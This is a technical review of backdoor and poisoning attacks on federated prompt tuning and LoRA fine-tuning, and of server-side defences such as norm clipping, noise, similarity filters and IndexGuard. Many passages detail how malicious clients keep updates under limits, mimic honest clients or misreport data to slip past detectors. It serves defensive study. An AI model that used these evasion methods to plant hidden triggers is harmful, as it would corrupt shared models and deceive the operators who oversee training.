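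The attack in *ShadowFPT* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) needed only one malicious client among 20. Each client held images of five classes that no other client had. After 20 rounds under FedAvg, the attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time, averaged over three datasets and three kinds of prompt, while the strongest of eight earlier attacks reached 61 per cent. The headline rise from 19.81 to 90.36 per cent is also measured against a rival attack, not a clean model. Clean accuracy is compared with the rival attack too, and was 5.8 points lower on one flower task, so the loss relative to training without an attacker may differ.

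### Why a frozen backbone helps the attacker

An attacker can satisfy the inequality above by changing the prompt P or the image x*, but the server receives only P. Suppose, hypothetically, that a photograph of a car scores 0.30 against the caption for "car" and 0.20 against the target, "bird". A poisoned prompt alone would have to close a gap of 0.10. If the trigger moves the image's vector so that the scores become 0.26 and 0.25, the prompt has to close a gap of only 0.01, and it can do so while resembling other clients' prompts.

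Freezing the model makes such a trigger practical. Under full fine-tuning, the model changes every round, so a trigger fitted to it in round 3 may fit badly in round 30. A frozen backbone stays the same for every client throughout training, and usually anyone can download it, so an attacker can fit a lasting trigger before the project starts. Zhai and colleagues found that fitting the trigger on unrelated public images worked as well as fitting it on the malicious client's own data.

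In their plot of the clients' prompts, the malicious prompt lies almost at the centre of the honest ones, while those from earlier attacks lie apart from them. A two-dimensional plot can hide differences in other dimensions. The attack's average success rate is stronger evidence, because it stayed between 96.6 and 98.3 per cent under all nine aggregation rules they tried, several of which discard or down-weight unusual updates.

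Part of that success comes from the trigger alone, without a planted backdoor. On Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, a random trigger succeeded 21 per cent of the time, averaged over the nine rules. The fitted trigger reached 50 per cent without any malicious training of the prompt, and the full attack reached 90 per cent. The poisoned prompt doesn't account for all of the remaining 40 points, because the malicious client also kept refitting its trigger to the current shared prompt during the full attack. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

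A trigger that works on a clean model exploits a weakness the model already had, so neither excluding the malicious client nor restoring an earlier prompt will remove that weakness. The trigger-free rate doesn't reveal it, because the clean model behaves normally until it sees the trigger. The procedure given earlier does, because it also runs the triggered inputs through the clean model. With the Caltech101 figures, it would attribute at most 40 of the 90 points to the attack on the training. Zhang and colleagues and Khan and colleagues don't report how often their fitted triggers succeed on a clean model, so some of their success may also come from weaknesses the model already had.

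It is also unknown how long these backdoors last after the malicious clients leave, because every client took part in every round in both *BadPromptFL* and *ShadowFPT*.

### Detecting poisoned prompts from image vectors

The detector in *SABRE-FL* relies on the same shift in f(x) that makes the attack work. The server adds noise triggers to some images from a public dataset, Caltech-101, and passes both the triggered and the clean images through the frozen image encoder. It then trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart by their vectors. During federated training, each client sends the vectors of its training images along with its prompt. The server runs the classifier on these vectors and excludes the m clients with the largest share flagged as triggered, where m is the assumed number of attackers.

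Khan and colleagues compared this with four existing defences. FLAME, which groups clients by their updates, clips the updates and adds noise, was the best of the four on most datasets. The attack success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

| Dataset | No defence | FLAME | SABRE-FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 93.9 | 16.4 | 7.6 |
| Flowers | 41.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| Textures | 34.8 | 8.7 | 6.8 |
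| Food | 20.6 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Pets | 16.3 | 7.8 | 4.4 |

Clean accuracy stayed within 1.3 points of the undefended model. A detector trained on flower images instead of Caltech-101 did about as well.

The method requires the server to receive vectors computed from each client's private images, which secure aggregation would hide. Khan and colleagues argue that these vectors reveal little about the images, but they acknowledge that reconstruction attacks are improving. The server must also trust that the vectors come from the images the client trained on. Because the detector never examines the prompt itself, its protection depends on malicious clients reporting honestly.

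The server also needs a good estimate of m, because it removes m clients in every round, even when there are no attackers. Removing one or two honest clients by mistake did little harm to accuracy, but missing attackers made the attack more successful. On textures, the success rate was 11 per cent with one attacker left in and 26 per cent with four. In a larger test with 32 clients, the detector cut the success rate on aircraft from 90 to 25 per cent, a much weaker result than in the main experiment.

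On one dataset, the detector failed completely when the data was split unevenly. With a nearly even split, the aircraft backdoor succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time under the detector. With the most uneven split, it succeeded 90 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent with no defence. An auditor would expect such a split among organisations with specialised data.

Khan and colleagues trained the *SABRE-FL* detector on noise triggers similar to those they tested it on. Zhai and colleagues did not include *SABRE-FL* among the nine rules they tested, so its performance against their patch trigger is an open question.

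### What carries over to text

All three successful attacks start from an image, whose pixels an attacker can change by any small amount until the encoder responds as desired. An attacker can't adjust words this way, only replace one with another. Cai, Xu and colleagues (2022) therefore had to use an approximation in *BadPrompt*, which attacked prompt-tuned text classifiers outside federated learning. They also found that when the training set was small, in one case 32 examples, ordinary poisoning raised the success rate only by greatly lowering clean accuracy. Their own attack avoided most of that loss, but it trained the language model's parameters as well as the prompt, so it doesn't show whether the attack would work on a frozen backbone. A text trigger is also easier to notice, because a reader can see an odd phrase but not faint noise in a photograph.

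Language models also differ from CLIP in architecture. When CLIP's prompt is on the text side, f(x*) doesn't depend on P, so a fitted trigger moves the image's vector by the same amount in every round. In a language model, the soft prompt and the user's text pass through the same layers, so each change to the shared prompt also changes how the model processes the trigger, and a fitted trigger might wear off sooner. However, the attack by Zhai and colleagues still succeeded 98 per cent of the time on average when the prompt went into the image encoder, so the image results give little reason to count on this.

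The frozen backbone does carry over from images to language, because clients in a language project also share one base model, often a public one. The optimised triggers of Cui and colleagues, described earlier, show that an attacker can fit a text trigger to a model. *FedPrompt* tested only an ordinary trigger, not one fitted to the model, and an unfitted trigger did badly on images as well. No published experiment appears to combine a fitted text trigger with federated prompt tuning of a language model. Until one does, the small size of a soft prompt is no reason to test it less thoroughly than a LoRA adapter.

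### Other small adapters

There is little evidence on other adapter types in federated language models, and Chen and colleagues describe backdoors in federated fine-tuning as underexplored in general. The label "prompt" also covers very different updates. P-tuning, which trains an extra network to produce the prompt, required each *FedPrompt* client to send 25.4 million values instead of about 16,000. *FedPrompt* measured only the accuracy of P-tuning, so its poisoning result does not cover P-tuning.

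The closest comparison is Li and colleagues' attack on refusals, which used no trigger. Besides LoRA, they tested (IA)³, which trains vectors that rescale the model's internal signals, and LayerNorm tuning, which trains only the scaling values in the normalisation layers. On Llama 2, these have about 0.6 million and 0.3 million trainable values, against 40 million for their LoRA adapter. With the two smaller methods, the rate of harmful answers typically reached 40 to 60 per cent, less than in most of the LoRA runs described earlier. The model also learned the medical task less reliably with these methods, and sometimes got worse at it. The lower rate of harmful answers may only mean that the model learned less overall.

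*From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) studies a different kind of attack on federated language models, which it calls a privacy backdoor. The server is the attacker and sets up an adapter at the embedding layer so that the combined update reveals clients' training data. Testing the model's answers for hidden triggers would not uncover this attack.

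## Checking the size of client updates

The server can measure the size of each client's update before averaging it, whatever kind of adapter the clients train. The usual measure is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared values. A 2 × 2 matrix of ones has a norm of 2.

### What a limit on length prevents

Norm clipping shrinks any update Δ that is longer than a limit M to length M:

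clip(Δ) = Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖ / M)

Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, describe FedAvg with this step and added random noise. They credit Sun and colleagues (2019) with showing that the combination resists backdoors in some settings.

In this example, one of ten equally weighted clients is malicious. Its update points entirely in the direction that plants the backdoor, while the nine honest updates, each of length about 1, have no component in that direction. The table shows how far the shared model moves towards the backdoor in one round.

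| Length of the malicious update | No clipping | Clipping at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.15 |

If the server doesn't clip updates, a client that multiplies its update by ten cancels the dilution from averaging in a single round. Clipping limits that client to 1.5 times the influence of one that sends an update of ordinary length.

In general, f malicious clients out of K can move the average by at most fM/K per round. Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026) prove the same bound in *PVBRF-ID* for a server that rejects oversized updates, with K replaced by the number of updates it accepts, so the bound is higher when the server rejects honest updates. If the server in the example rejected four honest updates, a malicious update of length 1.5 would make up a sixth of the average and move it by 0.25.

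In one test of the norm limit, ten simulated oilfield sites trained a small network of 2,319 parameters to classify network traffic. Two malicious sites reversed their honest updates and multiplied them by four before sending them. Under plain FedAvg, the model's F1 score, averaged over the traffic classes, fell from 0.706 to 0.091. The norm limit alone kept it at 0.691.

Attackers also have their own reason to avoid large multipliers, which can break the shared model. When Chen and colleagues doubled the malicious updates in their federated Llama runs, the shared model collapsed and repeated "2024", one of the trigger words. Because the second-order part of the effective update grows with the square of the multiplier, the damage can grow faster than the multiplier.

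### A normal-sized push, repeated

In the ten-client example, a malicious client that stays at the limit of 1.5 moves the shared model by 1.05 in seven rounds, slightly further than the unclipped attacker did in one. Clipping delays that attack by six rounds, unless honest training erases the backdoor in the meantime.

In tests by Aljumaily and colleagues, the norm check did not help against attackers who knew the limit and sent updates at 95 per cent of it. With three malicious sites out of ten, the F1 score was 0.039 with the check and 0.046 without it. Those attackers wanted to ruin the model, but limiting the size of updates also failed to stop backdoors whose updates were of ordinary size. Two sites labelled malicious traffic as normal whenever it carried a trigger, and the backdoor worked every time under plain averaging. It still worked 99 per cent of the time when the servers also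 clipped every update to the length of a reference update, which they trained on a small clean dataset.

Tripling the backdoor updates made the attack less effective. It succeeded 90 per cent of the time against the norm limit alone, but only 5 per cent once the servers also tested direction and clipped. Clipping alone can't explain why tripling weakened the attack, because it should leave a tripled update and an ordinary one the same length. A likely cause is that the servers rejected anything longer than 3.5 times the reference. The median honest update was 1.22 times the reference, and three times that is about 3.7. The servers probably rejected many of the tripled updates and clipped the rest.

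Backdoors also took hold in the image experiments of Vuillod and colleagues, although the server clipped every update to a norm of 1.

When the server clips updates, raising the poison rate helps the attacker little once the backdoor makes up much of the update. Suppose a malicious update has an ordinary part of length 1 and, at right angles to it, a backdoor part of length b, and the server clips the whole update to length 1. The backdoor part then has length b/√(1 + b²) after clipping. That is 0.71 when b is 1, 0.89 when b is 2 and 0.97 when b is 4, so quadrupling b from 1 to 4 adds only 37 per cent. But if b starts at 0.1, doubling it nearly doubles what survives. Chen and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues didn't test this in the experiments on poison rates described earlier, because they varied the rate under plain averaging.

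### Choosing the limit

A limit tight enough to be effective can exclude honest clients whose data is unusual. Aljumaily and colleagues trained models without attackers under several limits, each a multiple of the reference update's length, and compared the third of sites whose traffic was most typical to the third whose traffic was least typical.

| Limit | Honest updates rejected | Typical sites accepted | Unusual sites accepted |
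|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the reference | 43.5% | 82.4% | 33.7% |
| 2.5 times | 9.2% | 95.8% | 86.0% |
| 3.5 times | 0.9% | 99.2% | 99.6% |

In a hospital project, the tightest limit would mostly exclude hospitals with unusual patients. Clipping loses less information than rejection because it keeps the direction of an unusual client's update. In the oilfield test, clipping to the reference length lowered the clean F1 score only from 0.708 to 0.697.

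The limit also has to change during training, since updates usually shrink as the model converges and a limit that suits round 1 may be far too high by round 30. A reference update shrinks too, but the server needs clean data to train one. FLAME, one of the defences that Chen and colleagues tested, uses the median length of the clients' updates. As long as malicious clients are a minority, they cannot push the median beyond the range of the honest lengths.

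The total norm also doesn't show how an update is distributed across the weight matrices. If an adapter covers 64 matrices and its update has a total norm of 1, spread evenly, each matrix has a norm of 0.125. An update that changes only one matrix with the same total norm has eight times that norm in the matrix it changes, so the server should also record the norm of each matrix.

### Why checking A and B separately fails

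A LoRA client sends two factors, A and B, and the simplest check measures the norm of each. But these norms don't determine the norm of the effective update BA. In the three examples below, every A and B has a norm of √2, or about 1.41, and semicolons separate the rows of each matrix.

| B | A | BA | Norm of BA |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1 0; 1 0] | [0 0; 1 1] | [0 0; 0 0] | 0 |
| [1 0; 0 1] | [1 0; 0 1] | [1 0; 0 1] | 1.41 |
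| [1 0; 1 0] | [1 1; 0 0] | [1 1; 1 1] | 2 |

A check on the separate norms cannot tell these three clients apart, although the first changes nothing and the third makes the largest change possible. The check still has some value, because the norm of a product never exceeds the product of the norms:

‖BA‖ ≤ ‖B‖ · ‖A‖

Limits of 1.41 on each factor therefore cap the effective update at 2.

The bound gets looser as the rank grows. If both factors have norm L and spread it evenly over r matching directions, their product has norm L²/√r, while the bound is L². At rank 16, the bound is then four times the product's actual norm. The gap is usually smaller for adapters from honest clients, which rarely spread their changes so evenly. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, measured how many directions trained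 adapters effectively use. In a language model with half a billion parameters, standard LoRA at rank 896 used about 361.

Factor norms can also raise false alarms, because multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 leaves BA unchanged. In the second example above, the norms of B and A would become 14.1 and 0.14, and a limit on B would flag a client whose effect on the model has not changed. *PRISM* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) identifies this as a basic flaw in clipping LoRA factors for privacy, since the outcome depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

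Measuring the changes ΔB and ΔA instead of the whole factors doesn't solve the problem, because the first-order effect of ΔB is ΔB·A, which is larger when the shared A is larger. A fixed limit on the factor changes may therefore allow larger effective changes as the shared adapter grows.

### Measuring the effective update cheaply

The server can compute the norm of BA exactly without building BA. The squared norm of any matrix M is the trace of MᵀM, the sum of its diagonal entries. For M = BA this is the trace of AᵀBᵀBA, and moving the last matrix to the front doesn't change a trace, so

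‖BA‖² = tr((BᵀB)(AAᵀ))

Both BᵀB and AAᵀ are only r × r. In the third example, both are [2 0; 0 0], so the trace of their product is 4 and the norm is 2. In the first, AAᵀ is [0 0; 0 2] and the trace is 0. The trace still has to be multiplied by (α/r)², with the project's own α, not a value the client reports.

A single client's update is the change from the shared adapter it received. If the client received B and A and returned B′ and A′, that change is

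B′A′ − BA = ΔB·A′ + B·ΔA

The right-hand side is a product PQ, where P places ΔB and B side by side and Q stacks A′ on top of ΔA. The change therefore has rank at most 2r, and the same trace formula gives its norm from two 2r × 2r matrices.

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) gives a related formula for the inner product of two adapters, which the server can also use to compute the norm of their difference. This requires subtracting large, nearly equal numbers. If each adapter has a norm of about 10 and their difference has a norm of 0.01, the server has to recover a squared norm of 0.0001 from numbers near 100, and single-precision arithmetic can be off by several per cent. The stacked form largely avoids this error.

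For one 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix at rank 16, building BA takes 4,096 × 4,096 × 16, or about 268 million, multiplications, and squaring its entries takes another 17 million. The trace formula takes 2 × 16 × 16 × 4,096 multiplications for the two small matrices and 256 for the trace. The total is about 2.1 million, 136 times fewer. Measuring the change from the last round takes about 8.4 million because its factors are twice as wide. Doing this for ten clients with 64 adapted matrices each takes 5.4 billion multiplications per round, which one modern processor can do in a few seconds at most.

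If a client's effective change is too large, the server can shrink ΔB and ΔA by the same factor and measure again. Halving both doesn't exactly halve the effective change, because its second-order part shrinks to a quarter, so the server may have to repeat the step. The server should also measure the change in the shared adapter after averaging, because averaging creates cross terms.

Under secure aggregation the server can't see the factors, so it needs cryptography to check any norm. In Aljumaily and colleagues' system, each client splits its update into two random-looking shares and sends them to two independent servers. Together the servers learn only whether the update passed. Each value takes 32 bytes to send, so the rank-32 Llama 2 adapter counted earlier would need 537 megabytes per client per round instead of 34. Their proof that the arithmetic never overflows covers models of up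 to about 524,000 values, and they simulated several of the cryptographic steps. Their servers check the norm of a plain list of values. Checking the norm of BA would take more rounds of secure multiplication, because the squared norm multiplies four secret values instead of two.

### A test on language models

*Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used federated language models to test the gap between factor checks and the effective update. Two of the ten clients were malicious and worked independently, and the server averaged A and B separately. The attack degraded or biased the models' answers in general and planted no trigger, so the results show a weakness in the check but don't measure backdoor success.

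The models were LLaMA with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters, ChatGLM-6B and GPT-2. The damage varied widely. ChatGLM's perplexity rose from 21 to 70 and its grammar errors from 3.9 to 13.3, while GPT-2's perplexity fell slightly. The share of openly malicious answers rose in all five models, from 0–3.1 per cent to 0.7–6.6 per cent. The headline increase of 833 per cent in the smallest LLaMA was a rise from 0.81 to 7.56 per cent on questions about geography and engineering. For the 13-billion model, the BLEU score falls from 0.83 to 0.71 in the text but rises from 0.77 to 0.83 in the table.

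A norm threshold of 2.5 standard deviations flagged none of the malicious clients. FoolsGold, a detector that looks for clients whose updates resemble one another, caught 1.2 per cent of them. Spectral Signatures, which looks for unusual directions in the updates, caught none and wrongly flagged 13.65 per cent of the honest clients.

The result for the norm threshold may partly reflect how the threshold was set. If the standard deviation comes from the same ten clients, two equally large outliers can never be more than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If eight norms are 0 and two are x, the mean is 0.2x and the standard deviation is 0.4x, so the outliers are exactly 2 standard deviations above the mean. A project with few clients should compare each norm with the median instead.

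Dong and colleagues recommend checking the product as well, but warn that this gives up part of LoRA's efficiency. The operation count above suggests that the loss is small. They did not test whether a product check would have caught their attack, and a malicious update whose product has an ordinary norm would pass it.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits each client's influence more strictly. The server clips each update, averages the results and adds random noise, so that the shared model reveals little about whether any one client took part. Adding or removing a client changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small failure probability δ. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. At ε = 3, the factor is about 20.

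Chen and colleagues tried standard differential privacy with ε = 3 and a noise multiplier (the noise level relative to the clipping limit) of 2.8. The attack success rate fell to zero for all five triggering schemes, but this isn't evidence of a usable defence, because the model produced nonsense and so couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions. The noise may not be the only cause of the nonsense, since their undefended model was also badly damaged.

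The size of the adapter helps to explain the damage. If the server adds the noise in the usual way, each value of the ten-client average receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.28M. Over the adapter's 16,777,216 values, the noise has a total length of about 1,150M (0.28M × 4,096), while the average of the clipped updates is at most M long. Much of that noise may point in harmless directions, though.

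The stated ε also looks too low. The accounting formula that Aljumaily and colleagues use gives an ε of about 9.7 for 20 rounds with every client taking part and a noise multiplier of 2.8. Keeping ε to 3 over the whole run would need more noise.

Their own model was small enough to tolerate noise. Clipping and noise at a multiplier of 0.5 left the ordinary-sized backdoor at 99 per cent success. Also limiting each value of the average cut success to 41 per cent at that multiplier, 15 per cent at 1 and 9 per cent at 2, while the clean F1 score fell from 0.708 to 0.689, 0.680 and 0.615. At a multiplier of 1, ε was 41, which gives almost no privacy guarantee, and they describe the noise as a heuristic defence.

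Weaker noise did little to protect the language models. Chen and colleagues also tested FLAME's noise, which adapts to the size of the clients' updates, and the backdoors still worked on between 47 and 87 per cent of triggered inputs.

LoRA adds a further complication, because noise on the factors is not the same as noise on the effective update. Wang and Zhang show that if every value of both factors receives noise with variance τ², the expected squared length of the first-order noise in BA is

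τ² (d‖A‖² + k‖B‖²)

where d and k are the numbers of rows and columns of the weight matrix. There is also a second-order term, dkrτ⁴, from multiplying one factor's noise by the other's. In the 2 × 2 example where both factors are the identity matrix, the first-order part is 8τ². After rescaling the factors by 10 and 1/10, the effective update is the same but the first-order part is about 400τ². A project that tries noise should therefore measure it on BA, and report text quality next to every attack success rate.

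## Checking how similar client updates are

A malicious client can keep its update at an ordinary length, but the update still has to push the shared model towards the backdoor. The server can therefore also compare the directions of the clients' updates. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(Δ_i, Δ_j) = (Δ_i · Δ_j) / (‖Δ_i‖ ‖Δ_j‖)

Here Δ_i is client i's update, written as one long list of numbers. The cosine similarity is 1 for two updates that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. For example, the updates (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. An update's length doesn't affect the result, so a client that multiplies its update by 1.2 keeps the same similarity to every other client.

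In an adapter with 16.8 million values, two unrelated random updates almost always have a similarity within 0.001 of zero. Even a similarity of 0.05 therefore means two clients learned something in common.

As with norms, the factors can mislead. Since (−B)(−A) = BA, two clients whose factors point in opposite directions can make the same change to the model. The server can compare effective updates without building them, because their inner product is

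⟨B1A1, B2A2⟩ = tr((B1ᵀB2)(A2A1ᵀ))

and both brackets are only r × r. The stacked form from the previous section extends this to the change since the last round.

### Filters that look for the odd one out

Older filters treat the malicious update as an outlier. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its K − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where K is the number of clients and f is the assumed number of attackers. The server keeps only the update with the lowest score.

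FLAME groups updates by direction using HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups and leaves out isolated points. It discards updates outside the main group before applying the clipping and noise described earlier. FreqFed first converts each update into frequency components and keeps only the low-frequency ones. It then clusters the updates by these components and averages the updates in the largest cluster.

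These filters work only if honest clients form the main group. In the following example, ten clients send updates of length 1, so the squared distance between any two updates is 2 − 2cos, where cos is their cosine similarity. Three clients are malicious and share a trigger, which gives their updates a cosine similarity of 0.95 to one another. With f = 3, Krum scores each update by adding up its five smallest squared distances to other updates.

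| | Honest clients with similar data | Honest clients with unrelated data |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two honest clients | 0.7 | 0 |
| Similarity of an honest and a malicious client | 0.4 | 0 |
| Score of an honest update | 5 × 0.6 = 3.0 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Score of a malicious update | 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 1.2 = 3.8 | 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 2 = 6.2 |
| Update that Krum keeps | honest | malicious |

The malicious updates are equally similar to one another in both columns. When the honest clients' updates have little in common, Krum discards all seven and builds the next shared model from a malicious one.

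### Which factor varies between honest clients

Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning*, measured how much honest clients' LoRA adapters differ. Three clients each fine-tuned RoBERTa-large to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The A factors were more similar across clients than the B factors, which grew less similar as the data became more uneven.

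They explain this with a simplified linear model in which one factor stays fixed while the other trains. The best B then depends on the distribution of the client's inputs, but the best A does not. (The derivation uses the inverse of B, which doesn't exist because B is a tall, narrow matrix. The usual substitute, the pseudo-inverse, leads to the same conclusion.)

The A factors are similar partly because all clients start from the same values. Suppose every client starts from an A of length 10, and two clients then make changes of length 1, at right angles to each other and to the starting point. Their final A factors have a similarity of 100/101, or 0.99, although the similarity between their changes is 0. B starts at zero, so its starting value doesn't inflate its similarity in the first round. A server should therefore compare the changes ΔA and ΔB, and record the two results separately.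 When data is uneven across clients, honest clients are likely to differ most in B.

### A detector that looks for agreement

Chen and colleagues turned the older assumption around. Their detector, FedGraph, looks for clients that agree too closely, because attackers with a common trigger and target train towards the same goal. FoolsGold also looks for agreement, but it compares updates more directly. FedGraph takes the following steps in every round:

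1. The server computes the cosine similarity of every pair of updates, which makes 45 pairs for ten clients. It draws a graph with one node per client and joins two clients if their similarity is above 0.8.
2. The server describes each client by three numbers. Degree centrality is how many clients it has a link to. Betweenness centrality is how often it lies on the shortest path between two others. Closeness centrality is higher when its paths to the others are short.
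3. HDBSCAN clusters these three-number descriptions, with a minimum cluster size of just over half the clients (six of ten). Clients outside the cluster get zero weight, and the server averages the rest.

In one published round, each of the four attackers was linked to the other three, while the six honest clients had no links at all. The honest clients therefore had identical descriptions and formed the majority cluster. In another round, the honest clients were linked too, each to the other five, and again formed the majority. Ordinary clustering by direction should also have worked in that round, so FedGraph's advantage lies mainly in rounds where honest clients' updates point in different directions.

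Betweenness was zero for every client in both examples, but over the whole experiment, removing it lowered the share of attackers caught the most, from 95.5 to 84.5 per cent.

The main detection test used the attacks, described earlier, that taught Llama to give insulting replies. The table shows averages over the five triggering schemes. The last column is calculated from the first two and a starting malicious share of 40 per cent.

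| Filter | Malicious clients caught | Honest clients wrongly removed | Malicious share of the remaining clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 15.94% | 49.5% | about 52% |
| FreqFed | 23.25% | 51.66% | about 51% |
| FedGraph | 95.5% | 2.33% | about 3% |

FLAME and FreqFed removed honest clients more often than malicious ones, so they gave the attackers a larger share of the average than plain FedAvg did. (The five FLAME rates in the paper average 19.0 per cent, not the printed 15.94.) The backdoors still worked on 49 to 88 per cent of triggered prompts under FLAME, but none worked under FedGraph.

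FedGraph did less well on some other targets. Llama still complied with 21 per cent of harmful requests when given the trigger "Current year: 2024", and two attacks that made the model refuse ordinary requests still succeeded 15 and 18 per cent of the time. All three rates exceed the 10 per cent maximum given in the abstract.

The similarity check adds little computation. With 50 clients, it raised the server's computing time from 0.11 to 0.75 seconds per round. That made a round with only two local training steps about 20 per cent longer, and would add proportionally much less to a longer round.

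### Where agreement gives too little to go on

The detector weakens when honest clients differ a great deal. With the most uneven data split, FedGraph caught 85 per cent of attackers on average, but only 56.25 per cent of those using the year trigger. In that run it also wrongly removed 15 per cent of honest clients. The backdoor still failed, and Chen and colleagues don't explain why. Their uneven splits divided the data by text length, a milder difference than that between a children's hospital and a cancer clinic.

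Detection is also harder when there are few attackers. With one malicious client in ten, FedGraph caught it in 30 to 40 per cent of rounds, since there was no other malicious update for its update to resemble. Most of the backdoors were also weak in that test without a defence, although the strongest reached 37 per cent success. With three attackers, the detection rate was between 73 and 80 per cent for four of the schemes but 17 per cent for the year trigger, which succeeded 34 per cent of the time with the detector and 31 per cent without it.

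FedGraph needs an honest majority whose members look alike in the graph. Suppose four attackers are all linked to one another, three similar hospitals are all linked to one another, and three unusual hospitals have no links. Each attacker has 3 links, each similar hospital has 2, and each unusual hospital has 0. The similar hospitals' link counts are closer to the attackers' than to the unusual hospitals', so the only cluster of at least six clients contains the attackers and the similar hospitals. The server would then remove the unusual hospitals and keep every attacker.

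Attackers who coordinate less should also be harder to find. In the experiment by Dong and colleagues, FoolsGold missed almost all of the independent attackers. Chen and colleagues argue that attackers who hide by using fewer clients or less poison also weaken their backdoor, but they did not test attackers who deliberately avoid resembling one another.

### Why the same filter worked elsewhere

FreqFed did far better in the experiments of Zhao, Hu and Liu, where honest clients held poisoned data without knowing it. Both FreqFed and Krum kept the attack success rate near zero while fewer than half of the ten clients were affected, and lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points. Both failed once most clients were affected. The backdoor hardly worked with one affected client even without a defence, so the runs with more affected clients are the more useful test of the defences.

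| | Zhao, Hu and Liu | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clients with poisoned data | honest | malicious |
| Poison rate in those clients | 10% | 50% |
| Multiplier on their updates | none | 1.2 |
| Split of the data | even | uneven by text length |
| Rank | 4 | 32 |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.0002 |
| Rounds | 100 | 10 or 20 |
| Result for FreqFed | success near zero below half | over half of honest clients removed |

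The most likely explanation is how the data was split. Clients with evenly split data learn much the same thing, as in the left column of the Krum example, so an update with a backdoor component stands out. Chen and colleagues also trained on only 1,000 examples across all ten clients, and small samples make honest updates noisier. Their higher poison rate probably made the attackers' updates more alike, which would make it easier to mistake the malicious group for the main one.

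Neither group tested these explanations by changing one setting at a time. Chen and colleagues varied how uneven the data was for FedGraph and FedAvg but not for FLAME or FreqFed. The difference might also come from how each group adapted FreqFed to LoRA factors, since its developers built it for ordinary federated models.

A project can find out which case it resembles before choosing a filter. In the clean run and the planted-backdoor run described earlier, the auditor records how similar each pair of clients' updates is in every round. If honest updates resemble each other more than they resemble poisoned ones, an outlier filter has a difference it can use. The same filter may remove honest clients if the poisoned updates are the most alike.

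### Comparing clients under secure aggregation

Secure aggregation rules out all of these checks because it hides each client's update from the server. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two clients hold 5 and 3 and agree on 37, they send 42 and −34. The server can't tell what either client started with, but the sum is still 8. Real systems use modular arithmetic so that the server can't learn anything about a client's update from its masked numbers.

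IndexGuard, the detector by Dogani and colleagues, adds a small message before the masked update. After local training, each client ranks the changes to its LoRA factors by absolute size and sends the server only the positions of the K largest. The server measures how far two clients' lists overlap:

overlap(i, j) = |S_i ∩ S_j| / K

S_i is client i's list of positions, and the numerator counts the positions that both lists contain. Suppose K = 4 and client 1 sends {3, 8, 15, 42}, client 2 sends {3, 8, 15, 77} and client 3 sends {3, 21, 50, 64}. Clients 1 and 2 overlap by 3/4, and client 3 overlaps with each of them by 1/4. If K were 5 per cent of all positions, two random lists would overlap by about 0.05.

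The server sorts the clients into two clusters and computes each cluster's cohesion, which is the average overlap between its members. It removes the smaller cluster if that cluster's cohesion is at least 0.05 above the median of the clusters' cohesions and it has at most 70 per cent as many members as the larger one. The remaining clients then take part in secure aggregation as usual.

In the main tests, 6 of 30 clients were malicious, each with a poison rate of 5 per cent. Detection accuracy, the share of clients that the detector classified correctly, was between 98.2 and 100 per cent over ten combinations of dataset and trigger. A detector that flagged nobody would have scored 80 per cent. The lowest result was 97.2 per cent with very uneven data and 95.4 per cent with 100 clients. Removing the attackers kept the backdoor's success rate low, but clean accuracy fell from 92.1 to 89.5 per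 cent on film reviews and from 69.0 to 65.1 per cent on news topics. Dogani and colleagues attribute the fall in clean accuracy to the loss of the attackers' data, most of which was clean.

The removal rule needs more care than these results suggest. Dogani and colleagues published the full set of overlaps for one run with nine attackers among 30 clients. The average overlap was 0.33 between attackers, 0.29 between honest clients and 0.24 between the two groups. The groups clearly differ, but the median cohesion is 0.31, so the attackers would have needed a cohesion of 0.36 rather than 0.33 for the stated rule to remove them. The near-perfect results must therefore depend on a different margin or on a detail the stated rule omits. A project should set the margin using its own runs with and without planted backdoors.

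The rule also can't flag a lone attacker, because cohesion requires at least two clients.

### Mixed triggers and dishonest reports

Attackers with different triggers don't form one tight group, so Dogani and colleagues added a condition that also removes a cluster if it overlaps unusually little with the majority. Detection accuracy was between 90 and 100 per cent for three pairs of triggers and 93.3 per cent for all three triggers together. These figures fit a test with nine attackers among 30 clients in which every mistake was a missed attacker, which would mean that three of the nine stayed in the project in the worst case. If neither condition flags anyone, the modified rule still removes the cluster that overlaps least with the majority, so it would remove honest clients in every round of a project without attackers.

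A client can also lie about its positions. Dogani and colleagues tested attackers whose reports mixed positions from poisoned training with positions from clean training. They measured the detector's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random attacker as more suspicious than a random honest client. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Share of differing positions taken from poisoned training | Detection accuracy | AUC | Attack success after 10 rounds, no defence |
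|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71.2% | 0.55 | 55.1% |
| 20% | 75.8% | 0.66 | 58.3% |
| 30% | 77.7% | 0.69 | 62.6% |
| 40% | 96.7% | 0.94 | 66.5% |
| 50% | 100% | 1.00 | 82.4% |

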